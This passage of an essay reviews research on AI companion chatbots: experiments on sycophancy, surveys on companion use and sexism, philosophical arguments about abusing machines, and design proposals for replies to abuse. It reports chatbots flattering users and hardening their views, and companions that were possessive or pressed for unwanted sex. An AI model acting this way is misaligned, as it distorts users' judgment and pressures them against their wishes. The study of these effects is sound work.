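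Real use may have larger effects than a single chat. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). But people who use a chatbot for months also have time to notice that it always agrees with them.

### Agreement and opinions

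Flattery can also make opinions more extreme. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment. Some participants discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their views, and others with a version that questioned those views. A third group talked to an unmodified version, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs.

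Across the experiments, people became more extreme and more certain in their views after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, and less so after talking to one that disagreed. They saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. The agreeable chatbot also inflated their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. People who think they are unusually empathetic have less reason to wonder whether they have hurt anyone.

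The third experiment separated two things a flattering chatbot does, giving the user facts that support his side and telling him he is right. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, while the validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An AI girlfriend who simply agrees when a man complains about women may therefore influence him less than a general chatbot that finds him statistics. However, none of the topics was women or relationships, and people may hold opinions on those subjects for more personal reasons.

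A chatbot can have this kind of effect without special instructions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people used a chatbot to help find the rule behind number sequences. An unmodified GPT model behaved much like one instructed to confirm their guesses, and its users grew more confident over three rounds (d = 0.24).

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed two of the weaknesses in Cheng's experiments, the lack of a neutral chatbot and the use of only one conversation. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. For the neutral chatbot, a second AI removed any validating language from the replies.

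| Outcome | Flattering compared with neutral | d |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | Lower | 0.20 |
| Preference for asking friends and family, rather than the chatbot, for advice | Weaker | 0.19 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | -0.08 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | -0.03 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

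Satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group. People in the neutral group felt noticeably better understood by other people than by the chatbot, while those in the flattering group felt almost equally understood by both. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (d = 0.18).

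These results fit the idea that a companion raises users' expectations of people without making them hostile. Participants saw their friends as much as before but enjoyed it less, though the difference was small and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. However, the chatbot forgot every conversation as soon as it ended. A companion that remembers the user's life might reduce satisfaction with friends further.

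Ibrahim and colleagues also tested, in another 1,099 people, whether flattery turns people against the person they are quarrelling with. One conversation with a flattering chatbot did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with a neutral chatbot. This makes it more likely that much of Cheng's effect came from the disapproving chatbot. The two results can both be true, though, because someone can blame a friend no more than before and still feel less need to apologise. Repeating Cheng's live chats with flattering, neutral and disapproving chatbots would show how much of the effect came from the disapproving one.

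### Trials of everyday use

Guingrich's three-week trial, the closest to ordinary companion use, compared Replika with word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their friendships and social lives, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported wanting company and support more than the word-game players did after one week and after two, but not at the end.

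To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations in a simple comparison, researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each group. Guingrich randomised 183 people, about 91 per group, which is enough to detect d = 0.41. Only 155 finished, 78 in one group and 77 in the other, which raises the threshold to 0.45. Detecting d = 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group. If the two groups had finished with identical averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still have run from about −0.3 to 0.3. So three weeks of Replika probably does not transform the average person's social life, but the trial could easily have missed an effect as big as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

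People in the trial who began with a stronger desire for company anthropomorphized Replika more (a coefficient of 0.54), and those who saw it as more human reported a bigger impact on their relationships (0.30). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of 0.16 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33), which accounts for a little over half of the link between wanting company and reporting an impact.

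People who saw more human qualities in the chatbot tended to report that it had a bigger impact on them, and Guingrich interprets this as the mechanism by which habits carry over from chatbots to people. The correlation is weak evidence for that mechanism, partly because the same people reported both their perceptions and the impact. People who saw human qualities in the word games also tended to report a bigger impact from the games. Replika users who saw it as more human tended to report that it had helped rather than harmed them, but this perception did not predict their scores on a separate questionnaire about their social lives.

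*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run with researchers from OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The trial had nine groups, one for each combination of chat mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

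Overall, people ended slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. No group went without ChatGPT, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. After adjusting for time spent, people who had either voice were a little less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics. All of these differences were a few hundredths of a point on scales of four or five points.

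Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and socialised less, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk to it. Someone whose friends moved away during the month might have socialised less and used ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

The table shows the smallest effect each trial could reliably detect if researchers only compared two groups at the end. Repeated measurements make the trials somewhat more sensitive than the table shows.

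| Comparison | People per group | Smallest d with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich, Replika and word games | About 78 | 0.45 |
| Fang and colleagues, any two of the nine groups | About 109 | 0.38 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, flattering and neutral | About 341 | 0.21 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | About 400 | 0.20 |

Neither Guingrich nor Fang and colleagues measured sexism, politeness or how participants treated anyone, and a man could become ruder to his girlfriend without becoming lonelier. They also did not vary how compliant the chatbot was, and most of Fang's participants had never used a companion app.

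### Surveys of people who chose to use AI this way

Surveys can reach people who choose to use companions. The most relevant survey on attitudes towards women is *Digital companions* (Arvidsson, 2026), a student project at Durham University that questioned 401 British men aged 18 to 25. Arvidsson measured what she calls relational AI use with 12 statements such as "I think of my AI as something like a companion or friend". The survey covered any AI, so a man who confides in ChatGPT could score as high as one with an AI girlfriend.

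| Attitude | Correlation with relational use (r) | Coefficient with all three attitudes in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sexism | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Entitlement | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Benevolent sexism | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Together, the three attitudes accounted for 25% of the variation in relational use. Relational use correlated much more strongly with hostile sexism than with loneliness (r = 0.18), the usual explanation for why young men befriend chatbots. The correlation with hostile sexism was also much stronger than the one between pornography and attitudes supporting violence against women (also 0.18).

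A tendency to agree with any statement on a questionnaire could explain some of this, but not all of it. People with that tendency will score high on sexism, entitlement and relational use alike, but they should also agree that they treat AI purely as a tool. Men who scored high on relational use instead tended to score low on that measure (r = -0.46).

Carryover probably isn't the whole explanation either. With r = 0.44, men one standard deviation above average in relational use should score about 0.9 standard deviations higher on hostile sexism than men one standard deviation below. If relational use raised hostile sexism by d = 0.2, about the largest effect flattery had in Ibrahim's three-week trial, it would account for less than a quarter of that gap. Years of use could have a larger effect, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the whole gap. Arvidsson suggests that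 entitled men may be drawn to something that is always available, asks for little and rarely challenges them.

The survey had no questions about how the men treated their chatbots, whether the chatbots had a gender, or how compliant they were. It included no women, so it can't show whether women who befriend AI are also more entitled than other women.

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) is a report on couples from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, both of which promote marriage. In its survey of young American adults who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, with men only slightly more likely than women to do so. That 15% is higher than the 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds in a recent Gallup survey, and far above the 2% to 3% of all adult internet users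 implied by the Elon poll.

Half of these users wished that their real partner behaved more like the AI, and 56% wished that their conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. About two thirds found it easier to talk about their feelings with the AI than with people. Over half had told their partner nothing, or only part of the truth, about their use of the AI. Users also reported less stable relationships and poorer communication with their partners.

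Willoughby and colleagues write in a heading of their report that these companions "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but they accept a few lines later that their data can't show which causes the other. People in failing relationships have an obvious reason to look for comfort elsewhere. The wish that a partner behaved more like the AI is better evidence of raised expectations, because it directly compares the two. But someone with an inattentive husband may have wished for the same things long before she tried a chatbot.

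*Researcher Examines Use of AI in Young Adults' Romantic Lives* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a study of companion use and romantic boundaries by Rebecca Ortiz of Syracuse University. Ortiz and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people aged 18 to 21, about 360 of whom had used AI for romantic companionship. Quite a few had used it to practise for real relationships. One had role-played ways of cheering up an unhappy partner, and others had practised flirting. For some users, romantic use was associated with less healthy beliefs and behaviour, but Ortiz described this as "related, not necessarily causing".

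Her main worry was apps that became sexually aggressive almost as soon as a user showed romantic interest, which is a poor example of consent for people still learning about it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary study of 16 young adults who had dated an AI, also describes companions that were possessive or jealous and pressed for sexual intimacy the user didn't want. If users learn from companions like these, they might learn to pester people. A survey that only records whether someone uses a companion can't distinguish these users from people whose companions always comply.

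### Evidence for selection

Men's attitudes can predict their interest in artificial partners before they have ever had one. *Sexist men show a greater interest in "robosexuality," study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which Connor Leshner and Jessica Johnson gave 223 Canadian students hypothetical scenarios about friendship and sex with robots. Men who scored higher on hostile sexism were more interested in sex with a robot. Almost none of them can have owned a sex robot, so owning one can't explain the link. However, the sample was small, and interest in a hypothetical robot is different from paying for a companion app.

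Selection may also explain why some people abuse machines. Strait and colleagues linked abuse of robots to general antisocial tendencies, but Burton and Gaskin found no link between politeness to Siri and politeness in general.

Ordinary people often like agreeable chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 55% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Probably far fewer people want an AI that submits to insults, so selection effects should be strongest among its users.

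Carryover could still add to selection, since the confluence model of sexual aggression predicts that hostile men would be the most susceptible to carryover.

### What would separate selection from carryover

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by surveying a large group of people repeatedly, starting before any of them use companions. Suppose men who never start using a companion score a steady 1.8 on a hostile sexism scale from 0 to 5. The table uses invented scores to show what each explanation predicts for men who do start.

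| Explanation | A year before starting | On starting | A year after starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Carryover only | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Both | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| A bitter divorce causes both | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A single survey, a year after the users had started, would find the users more sexist than other men in all four cases. Surveying them when they started and again a year later would reveal carryover, but could not distinguish long-standing hostility from hostility that followed a recent divorce. The earliest round, before they started, makes that distinction possible. Resentment after a divorce might also keep growing for a year, which would look like carryover, so researchers should compare new users with recently divorced men who did not take up a companion.

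Even a clear rise would not show that compliance caused it. If compliance were the cause, the rise should be larger among men whose companions give in than among men whose companions object, but men also choose which kind of companion they have. Changes that a company imposes on all users would help. For example, Replika's maker trained its chatbot to stand up for itself, which gave users a less submissive companion whether they wanted one or not. Surveys before and after such an update could show whether users' attitudes changed with it, provided that the most hostile users did not leave.

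No published study appears to have followed companion users' sexism over time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed existing AI companion users for a month, but it tracked how they saw a generic chatbot they talked to once a week.

Such a study would need to be big, mainly because few people start using a romantic companion in a given year. If 2% did, a panel of 10,000 people would contain 200 new users. Comparing them with everyone else would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2. Adjusting for earlier scores would lower the detectable difference to about d = 0.14, if scores a year apart correlate at 0.7. It would be much cheaper to add a few questions about companions and sexism to a large household survey that already interviews the same people every year than to start a new survey.

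## Moral objections that do not depend on measured effects

Even if a large, careful trial found that submissive AI companions do not change how users treat other people, many critics would still object to a man who spends his evenings degrading an AI girlfriend. Philosophers have given several reasons for objecting, mostly in debates about robots, but some of their arguments depend on evidence about effects.

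In these arguments, the machine is not a victim. *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, for example, argues that robots lack the moral status that makes a person's consent necessary.

Two users make good test cases because both send a chatbot messages that would hurt a person, yet most people would say neither does anything wrong. One is a woman who has a companion play her abusive boyfriend so that she can practise leaving him and ignoring his pleas. The other is a novelist who has a companion play a bully's victim while he writes the bully's lines. In the lists below, "empirical" marks a premise that evidence could refute.

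### Kant's argument about animals

Immanuel Kant thought that people have duties only to rational beings, which excluded animals. He still condemned cruelty to animals, because of what it does to people:

1. People have no duties to animals themselves.
2. People who become insensitive to animals' suffering are more likely to treat other people badly. (Empirical)
3. People have a duty not to make themselves more likely to treat others badly.
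4. So cruelty to animals is wrong.

Kate Darling has applied this argument to robots, as Coghlan, Vetere and colleagues explain in *Could social robots make us kinder or crueller to humans and animals?* In that version, the second premise is a claim about carryover, so a trial that found no carryover would defeat the argument. Sparrow (2020) calls it the "cruel habits" argument in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*. He looks for alternatives because people disagree so deeply about whether fantasy shapes behaviour that only those who already believe it does find the argument persuasive.

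Kant's argument could also hold for animals but not for machines. Someone who hurts a dog has to suppress sympathy for real pain, whereas someone who insults a chatbot may believe it feels none. Coghlan and colleagues nevertheless find some reason to think robots could affect people's characters, especially children's. The Conversation's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* gives the example of a robot that struggles, tries to flee and asks other people for help. Such a robot might provoke more pity, or more cruelty, than a fictional character does.

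Kant's argument gives no reason to criticise the woman, who is practising standing up to an abuser. Anyone who expects cruelty to carry over from a chatbot should also consider that her firmness may carry over. To judge the novelist by Kant's argument, we would need evidence on whether writing cruel lines dulls his sympathy.

### Cruelty as a vice in itself

Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, judges actions by the character they show. Sparrow uses it to argue that cruelty to a machine is bad whatever follows:

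1. Someone's character includes what they enjoy and imagine, as well as what they do.
2. Only a cruel person would enjoy tormenting a lifelike imitation of a person or animal. (Empirical, on one reading)
3. So someone who enjoys it shows real cruelty, even if they never hurt anybody.

One of his examples is an imaginary man with two robot butlers. The man is polite to the white one, but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Most people would call him a racist without asking how he treats his neighbours. A man who is courteous to a male assistant and vicious to an AI girlfriend seems open to a similar criticism.

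The second premise has two possible meanings. If enjoying simulated cruelty is part of what "cruel" means, the premise is true by definition, but we still don't know how serious this kind of cruelty is. If the premise means that people who enjoy simulated cruelty also feel less for real people, it is a psychological claim and could be false. The butler example is persuasive largely because we assume the man really looks down on black people.

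Even if the argument succeeds, it criticises the user rather than the product. If a companion only reveals cruelty the user already had, that is selection, and the companion has not made him worse. To criticise the designers, Sparrow (2017) adds the causal claim, in *Robots, rape, and representation*, that robots made for simulated rape would endanger their users' characters. Cappuccio and colleagues make a similar claim in *Sympathy for Dolores*, arguing that people who mistreat robots cultivate vices and damage their own characters.

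The virtue argument leads to sensible judgments in both test cases. The woman wants to be safe and the novelist wants to understand his characters, so neither enjoys the imagined suffering. But a man who did enjoy it could produce the same transcript as the novelist, so on this view nobody can tell from the words alone whether a user has done anything wrong.

### Why kindness to a machine might not count

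Sparrow does not think the argument works in reverse. In his view, someone who enjoys beating a robot dog is showing real cruelty, but someone who pats it every day and takes it for walks is not showing real kindness. He gives two reasons, the first of which is that people judge failed attempts to harm differently from failed attempts to help. A hopelessly incompetent attempt at murder is still nearly as bad as murder, but a hopeless attempt to help earns much less credit than helping.

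His second reason is that virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works, and a wise person would know that a robot cannot benefit from kindness. Vice does not require that understanding. It follows that a woman who is loving to her AI boyfriend for ten years gets no moral credit for it, while a man who torments his AI girlfriend deserves blame.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, objects that deliberate cruelty also takes understanding, because a person has to know what would cause harm. He adds that people can knowingly practise kindness on a machine to become kinder to people. The woman rehearsing her exit is practising courage in a similar way. Sparrow accepts that such practice might work, so he and Coeckelbergh disagree here mainly about whether the practice itself deserves praise.

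Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether people's judgements follow Sparrow's pattern. In the study, 146 American adults read stories about people treating robots well or badly, then rated how acceptable each act was and how virtuous the person seemed. They praised kindness about as strongly as they condemned cruelty. If Sparrow's pattern held, a graph of virtue against acceptability should bend in one direction, but for ratings of courage, such a curve explained 49.2% of the variation, barely more than a straight line did (48.9%).

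This is weak evidence against the asymmetry, because people's answers to the three questions about acceptability were barely consistent. Their reliability was 0.288, below the usual minimum of about 0.7. Sparrow could also reply that he is describing how people should judge, which a survey cannot settle.

### What a submissive companion expresses

Another argument concerns the meaning of the act. Sparrow developed it for sex robots, but it can be adapted to companions:

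1. Abusing a lifelike female machine represents abusing a woman. (Empirical, because it depends on how people understand the act)
2. Making or enjoying such a representation expresses contempt for women.
3. Expressing contempt for a group is wrong even if nobody acts on it.

Sparrow argues that users cannot settle the first premise by saying what the act means to them, because a community determines what an act means, just as it determines what a word means. On his account, a man who desires a woman-shaped robot purely as a robot is still representing sex with a woman, because that is how most people would see it.

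This leaves designers with a dilemma. If a sex robot can refuse, a user can ignore the refusal and act out a rape. If it always consents, it portrays a woman who never says no. Sparrow suspects there may be no ethical way to make sex robots modelled on women. The dilemma is less severe for chatbots, because a man can overpower a robot that refuses, but he cannot continue a scene if the chatbot stops replying. An always-compliant companion, however, still portrays a woman who never says no.

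The test cases show that representing abuse doesn't necessarily express contempt. The novelist's scenes can show a bully hurting someone without approving of the bully. The woman's rehearsal represents an abusive relationship in order to end it. The second premise is more plausible when the product presents the abuse as acceptable, as a companion does when it answers every insult with affection.

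### Companions as speakers

Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, argue that AI romance apps subordinate women through speech, as well as expressing contempt for them. They say their argument does not depend on any effect on users. They compare the apps to racist propaganda, which wrongs the people it caricatures even if nobody who sees it behaves any worse.

Their argument uses speech-act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed to explain how people do things by speaking. For example, a referee's offside call both describes the game and settles how play continues. Austin called authoritative rulings like this verdictives. He called speech that changes what is allowed, as when a parent sets a bedtime, exercitives. In 1993 Rae Langton used these ideas to argue that pornography can rank women as inferior and make it permissible to treat them that way.

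Mary Kate McGowan later pointed out that ordinary remarks can also change what is allowed. In an example from Holdier and Weirich, a dinner guest says that the yams are burnt and nobody objects, so the other guests can now mention it without causing new offence. Holdier and Weirich apply both ideas to romance apps:

1. By offering a partner with no will of its own, an app ranks women as characters who exist for the user. (Partly empirical)
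2. The app has the authority to make this ranking count. (Empirical)
3. Ranking a group as inferior with authority wrongs its members, whatever anyone does afterwards.

The first premise depends on facts about the products and their users. Holdier and Weirich treat immunity from rejection as built into romance apps, but Kindroid's companion refused to be owned when Diverting Hate tested it. Holdier and Weirich also say that most users are men, but Willoughby and colleagues found young men only slightly more likely than young women to talk regularly to a simulated partner. Holdier and Weirich could reply that society's long history of male dominance gives an obedient girlfriend a significance for women that an obedient boyfriend lacks for men.

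The second premise is harder to defend. A fan who shouts "offside" from the stands changes nothing, because fans have no authority over the game. Holdier and Weirich suggest that apps could get authority by becoming popular enough to set the standards for dating, or from the standing of large technology companies. Users might also accept an app's message by going along with it, for instance by using a slider to make a girlfriend more "shy" or more "flirty".

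The first two depend on how much influence the apps have or will gain. The third can happen now, but the remark about the yams changes only what is allowed within a single conversation. By the same reasoning, the slider lets a man change this particular character. It would change what he may do to women only if he or other people treated a rule about the character as a rule about women, which is very close to the kind of effect the argument was not supposed to depend on.

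Oddly, the argument implies that a romance app's design still ranks women as inferior even when the woman rehearsing her exit uses it to escape from a man who treats her that way. Holdier and Weirich could say that a sexist book remains sexist even when a reader learns something useful from it. The objection would then be to what the company publishes, and neither she nor the novelist would have done anything wrong, whichever chatbot he uses.

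### Danaher's reply

In *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, Danaher (2017) argues that many objections to sex robots rest on two claims: that the robots symbolise something bad, and that this symbolism will do harm. He accepts the first claim for at least some robots but does not think it settles the matter, because designers can remove the symbolism, for example by making a robot that sometimes refuses.

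Societies can also change what a practice means. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead as a mark of respect, but this spread a fatal brain disease, which gave them strong reason to show respect in another way. Danaher concludes that we should decide whether to accept sex robots by their consequences, and that we do not yet know what those are.

Danaher's reply does not fully answer the expressive argument. An insulting word is still an insult today, even if its meaning could have been different or may change later. The Fore also had a practical reason to change their custom, because it was killing them. If submissive companions had no good or bad effects, there would be no comparable reason to change what they symbolize, and the objection would remain. The reply is much stronger if companions do some good, such as comforting lonely people, because that benefit could outweigh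 an offensive symbol.

### Fiction, role-play and private freedom

Some defenders of fantasy say that a "magic circle" protects fiction from moral criticism. Sparrow has some sympathy with this view, because art would suffer if people treated every imagined desire as a real one. But people condemn racist entertainment, so fiction cannot be completely exempt.

Consensual role-play is a harder case for the expressive argument. A man and a woman who act out his domination of her may represent the same thing as a man with a submissive AI girlfriend. Her consent explains why he does not wrong her, but it doesn't explain why their game expresses no contempt for other women. Perhaps agreeing that it is only a game changes what it means, but a man who knows he is only playing with a chatbot could say the same. The remaining difference is that the woman can stop the game, which is part of a relationship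 where her wishes count. A companion that cannot refuse provides nothing similar.

Adults also have a strong claim to do as they like in private if they harm nobody. If companions had no effect on how users treat people, this would be a powerful argument against punishing users. Their behaviour could still deserve criticism, since people can be free to do something cruel or contemptuous. Danaher went further in his earlier *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, arguing for criminalising robots that replicate those acts even if no person is harmed. His later article puts much more weight on consequences.

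The defense that people should be free to do as they like in private protects companies less than it protects users, because companies advertise in public. Holdier and Weirich describe a sex toy with a built-in chatbot whose website advertised it as a replacement for "modern women". That advertisement is insulting to women however the toy's buyers behave. Sparrow also argues that designing a robot for simulated rape expresses contempt more strongly than using one, because designing it takes a team of engineers, funding and long, deliberate work.

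### The gamer's dilemma

In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck described a puzzle known as the gamer's dilemma. Most players see nothing wrong with murdering characters in a video game, but would be appalled by a game in which they sexually abused a child character. If the virtual murder is acceptable because it has no real victim, the virtual abuse seems acceptable for the same reason. Anyone who condemns the virtual abuse has to condemn the virtual murder too, or find a relevant difference between them.

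We would need evidence to say that virtual sexual abuse differs from virtual murder because only the abuse leads people to commit the real act. Sparrow points out that if raping robots causes rape, then "murdering" them should presumably cause murder. He also observes that most societies are much more willing to criticise depictions of sexual violence than of other violence, which he calls a striking double standard.

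The virtue and expressive arguments suggest better explanations. Players usually kill characters to win, and many would be just as happy with a different obstacle, whereas someone who seeks out simulated sexual abuse usually wants the abuse itself. The soldiers in a shooting game are also usually just opponents, so killing them expresses no contempt for a real group. Virtual murder seems much less acceptable without these differences. Many people who enjoy shooting games would object to one in which players hunted members of a particular ethnic group for fun.

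This may explain why insulting an AI girlfriend can seem worse than shooting a hundred virtual soldiers, although murder is far worse than an insult. A man who insults his AI girlfriend may want to humiliate her as an end in itself, and he may have made her female for that purpose. If he is cruel only because the story calls for it, he is more like an ordinary player, or the novelist.

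## Design rules for companion AI

A company can change how its companion responds to insults, orders and abusive role-play, and a government can require it to. Both would be easier to justify if someone had shown that users of less compliant companions treat people better. The main tests of replies to abuse measure only how well the replies stop users from insulting the chatbot.

### Tests of replies to abuse

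In an experiment published in 2020, Hyojin Chin, Lebogang Wame Molefi and Mun Yong Yi had participants abuse three conversational agents in turn. One agent avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one counterattacked. Participants felt less anger and more guilt with the empathetic agent and rated it the most capable. They rated the avoiding agent the most inappropriate and incompetent, although the big commercial assistants of the time mostly relied on avoidance. The guilt is encouraging, because guilt tends to restrain aggression. But the experiment required participants to be abusive, so their reactions may differ from those of someone who insults a companion by choice.

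Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, studied people who had chosen to be offensive. Their chatbot was an entry in an Amazon competition that Alexa customers could reach by saying "let's chat". In the logs of one such chatbot, more than 10% of conversations contained offensive language. When Li and colleagues' chatbot detected an offensive remark, it used one type of reply for the rest of the conversation, and the researchers counted how often the user offended again.

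| Type of reply | Conversations with another offence | Average turns until the next offence |
|---|---|---|
| Politely avoids the subject | 92% | 1.0 |
| Asks why the user said that | 95% | 1.1 |
| Avoids the subject, then asks about something else | 47% | 7.3 |
| Says the remark was inappropriate, then asks about something else | 47% | 6.8 |
| Sympathises with the user, then asks about something else | 43% | 6.7 |
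| Avoids the subject, uses the user's name, then asks about something else | 41% | 8.6 |

The chatbot roughly halved repeat offences by asking about something else, such as the user's favourite musician. When it told users that their remark was inappropriate, they offended again about as often as users whose remark it had politely avoided. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the sample sizes, runs from about 3 percentage points fewer repeat offences to 4 points more, so the objection did little to deter or provoke users.

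However, every objection in the test came with a change of subject, so the results don't show what an objection does on its own. The competition's rules also required the researchers to keep customers satisfied, which ruled out harsher replies such as withdrawing affection, and none of the replies they tested penalized the user.

A low rate of repeat offences can also be misleading. A user who stops making sexual remarks because he is now talking about music may not have changed his mind. A chatbot that ended the conversation after the first insult would record no repeat offences, even if the user then shouted at his girlfriend. Li and colleagues warn that a chatbot that changes the subject without mentioning the offence could lead users to think that offences go unnoticed in the real world too. The most successful replies in their test were therefore quite close to abuse tolerance.

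Both tests predate current chatbots, and neither measured how users treated other people. Guey and colleagues tested newer systems, but without real users. The Alexa customers had only just started talking to the chatbot, whereas someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might take its objections more seriously or might have learned to ignore them.

### Ways to make a companion less compliant

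Gu and colleagues, who proposed the idea of norm leakage, also suggest how to reduce it. They don't think that politeness towards AI is valuable in itself. Their concern is the habits that users might take into conversations with people, and they recommend systems that:

1. stay neutral and avoid subservience, even when users give blunt commands
2. respond to demeaning prompts with calm assertiveness instead of silently complying
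3. state the relevant norm when a request is uncivil
4. remain respectful without flattery or unwarranted agreement
5. make it clear that they are machines, especially when they express emotion or hand the user over to a human.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures might reduce carryover, increase it or have unintended effects, and that only experiments can show which.

Knox and colleagues would add consequences. After an abusive exchange, a companion might impose a timeout or become noticeably less engaged until the user tried to repair the relationship. This proposal is also untested.

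| Design | How it might help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, non-submissive replies | Ordering the companion about becomes less rewarding | Some users want deference, or may find neutrality cold |
| Stated limits | The user is reminded that a person would object | Limits without consequences may teach users to ignore objections |
| Refusing some role-play | The user gets less practice at abuse | Some harmless fiction and useful rehearsal is lost |
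| Timeouts or ending the conversation | Abuse has a consequence | A distressed user may lose support |
| Reminders that the companion is artificial | Habits may stay with the machine | Reminders interrupt the relationship and may undermine objections |
| Limits for minors | People still learning about relationships get more protection | Age checks also affect adults |

Most of these designs are meant to improve what users practise with the companion, whereas reminders are meant to keep that practice from affecting how they treat people. In a simple version of the learning model, a habit of snapping settles at the share of outbursts the companion gives in to, and 30% of the habit generalises to people. If nobody else corrects the user, his tendency to snap at people settles at 0.30 when the companion always gives in and 0.15 when it gives in half the time. Reminders that halved the generalisation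 to 15% would have the same effect as giving in half as often, and doing both would lower the tendency to 0.075.

That calculation assumes the measures don't interfere with each other, but they might. A user who has just read that his companion is only software has a good reason to dismiss its objections.

The existing experiments also give little support to reminding users that their companion is an AI. In Tey's and Harrell's experiments, people treated others worse after dealing with a partner labelled as an AI. These results don't show that reminders make people behave worse, because the comparison was with people who falsely believed their partner was human, and companion users normally know that it isn't. An experiment on reminders would need to vary how often users see them.

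How a companion phrases its objection may matter too. Knox and colleagues recommend that companions generally avoid expressing vulnerability or suffering, because users may feel obliged to protect them. A companion that weeps when insulted also gives a cruel user the reaction he may want. It would be safer for the companion to say that it won't continue the conversation in this way, without claiming to be hurt. That would fit both the second and fifth proposals by Gu and colleagues.

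Customisation can defeat any of these designs. If a user can remove a limit by rewriting the companion's personality, the limit mostly affects users who don't know how to do that. A company could let users choose a companion's tastes, voice and temperament but keep its response to abuse outside their control.

### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its chat apps. Claude was to do this only if the user asked it to, or in extreme cases, such as persistent abuse, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed. Anthropic added the feature mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but wanted inexpensive safeguards in case it did. In pre-release tests, Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic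 described as apparent distress when users sought harmful content.

The feature shows that a company can let a chatbot end conversations in an ordinary product, although Anthropic did not introduce it to improve users' manners. It would delay someone using Claude to write abusive messages by only a few seconds, because users can immediately start a new conversation or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

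A feature meant to reduce carryover would need a different design. The companion should explain why it is leaving, so that the user notices the consequence and connects it with what he did. It should also stay away long enough for its absence to matter to him. An hour might be enough for someone who talks to the companion every evening, whereas a permanent ban would end his chance to learn anything from it. Nobody yet knows what length of timeout works best, or whether any works.

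Timeouts could be dangerous for some users. A person who swears at a companion may also be desperate, and may be talking to no one else. Anthropic told Claude not to end conversations when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A companion app would need the same exception, so it would have to check for a crisis before imposing a timeout.

Frustration at being locked out is a less serious drawback, but it could cancel the benefit of a timeout. Researchers would therefore need to measure how users treat other people both on the day of a timeout and over the following months.

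### Fiction and false alarms

Any rule about abuse depends on detecting it, and false alarms can outnumber correct detections because most conversations aren't abusive. Suppose 5% of conversations include harassment by the user, roughly the share in Chu and colleagues' screenshots, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 48. If the companion objected whenever a conversation was flagged, more than half of its objections would be mistakes.

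Real detectors have to do more than recognise swear words. Li and colleagues counted repeat offences with a filter for offensive phrases, and about one in six of the remarks it flagged were not offensive. Such a filter also cannot distinguish a user insulting the companion from one writing dialogue for a villain, and dark role-play is common on Character.AI.

Refusing all abusive role-play would stop some users from rehearsing abuse, but it would also stop a novelist from writing a bully's lines and a woman from practising how to leave a violent boyfriend. Adults have a strong claim to write such scenes in private, so being unpleasant is not enough reason to refuse a scene.

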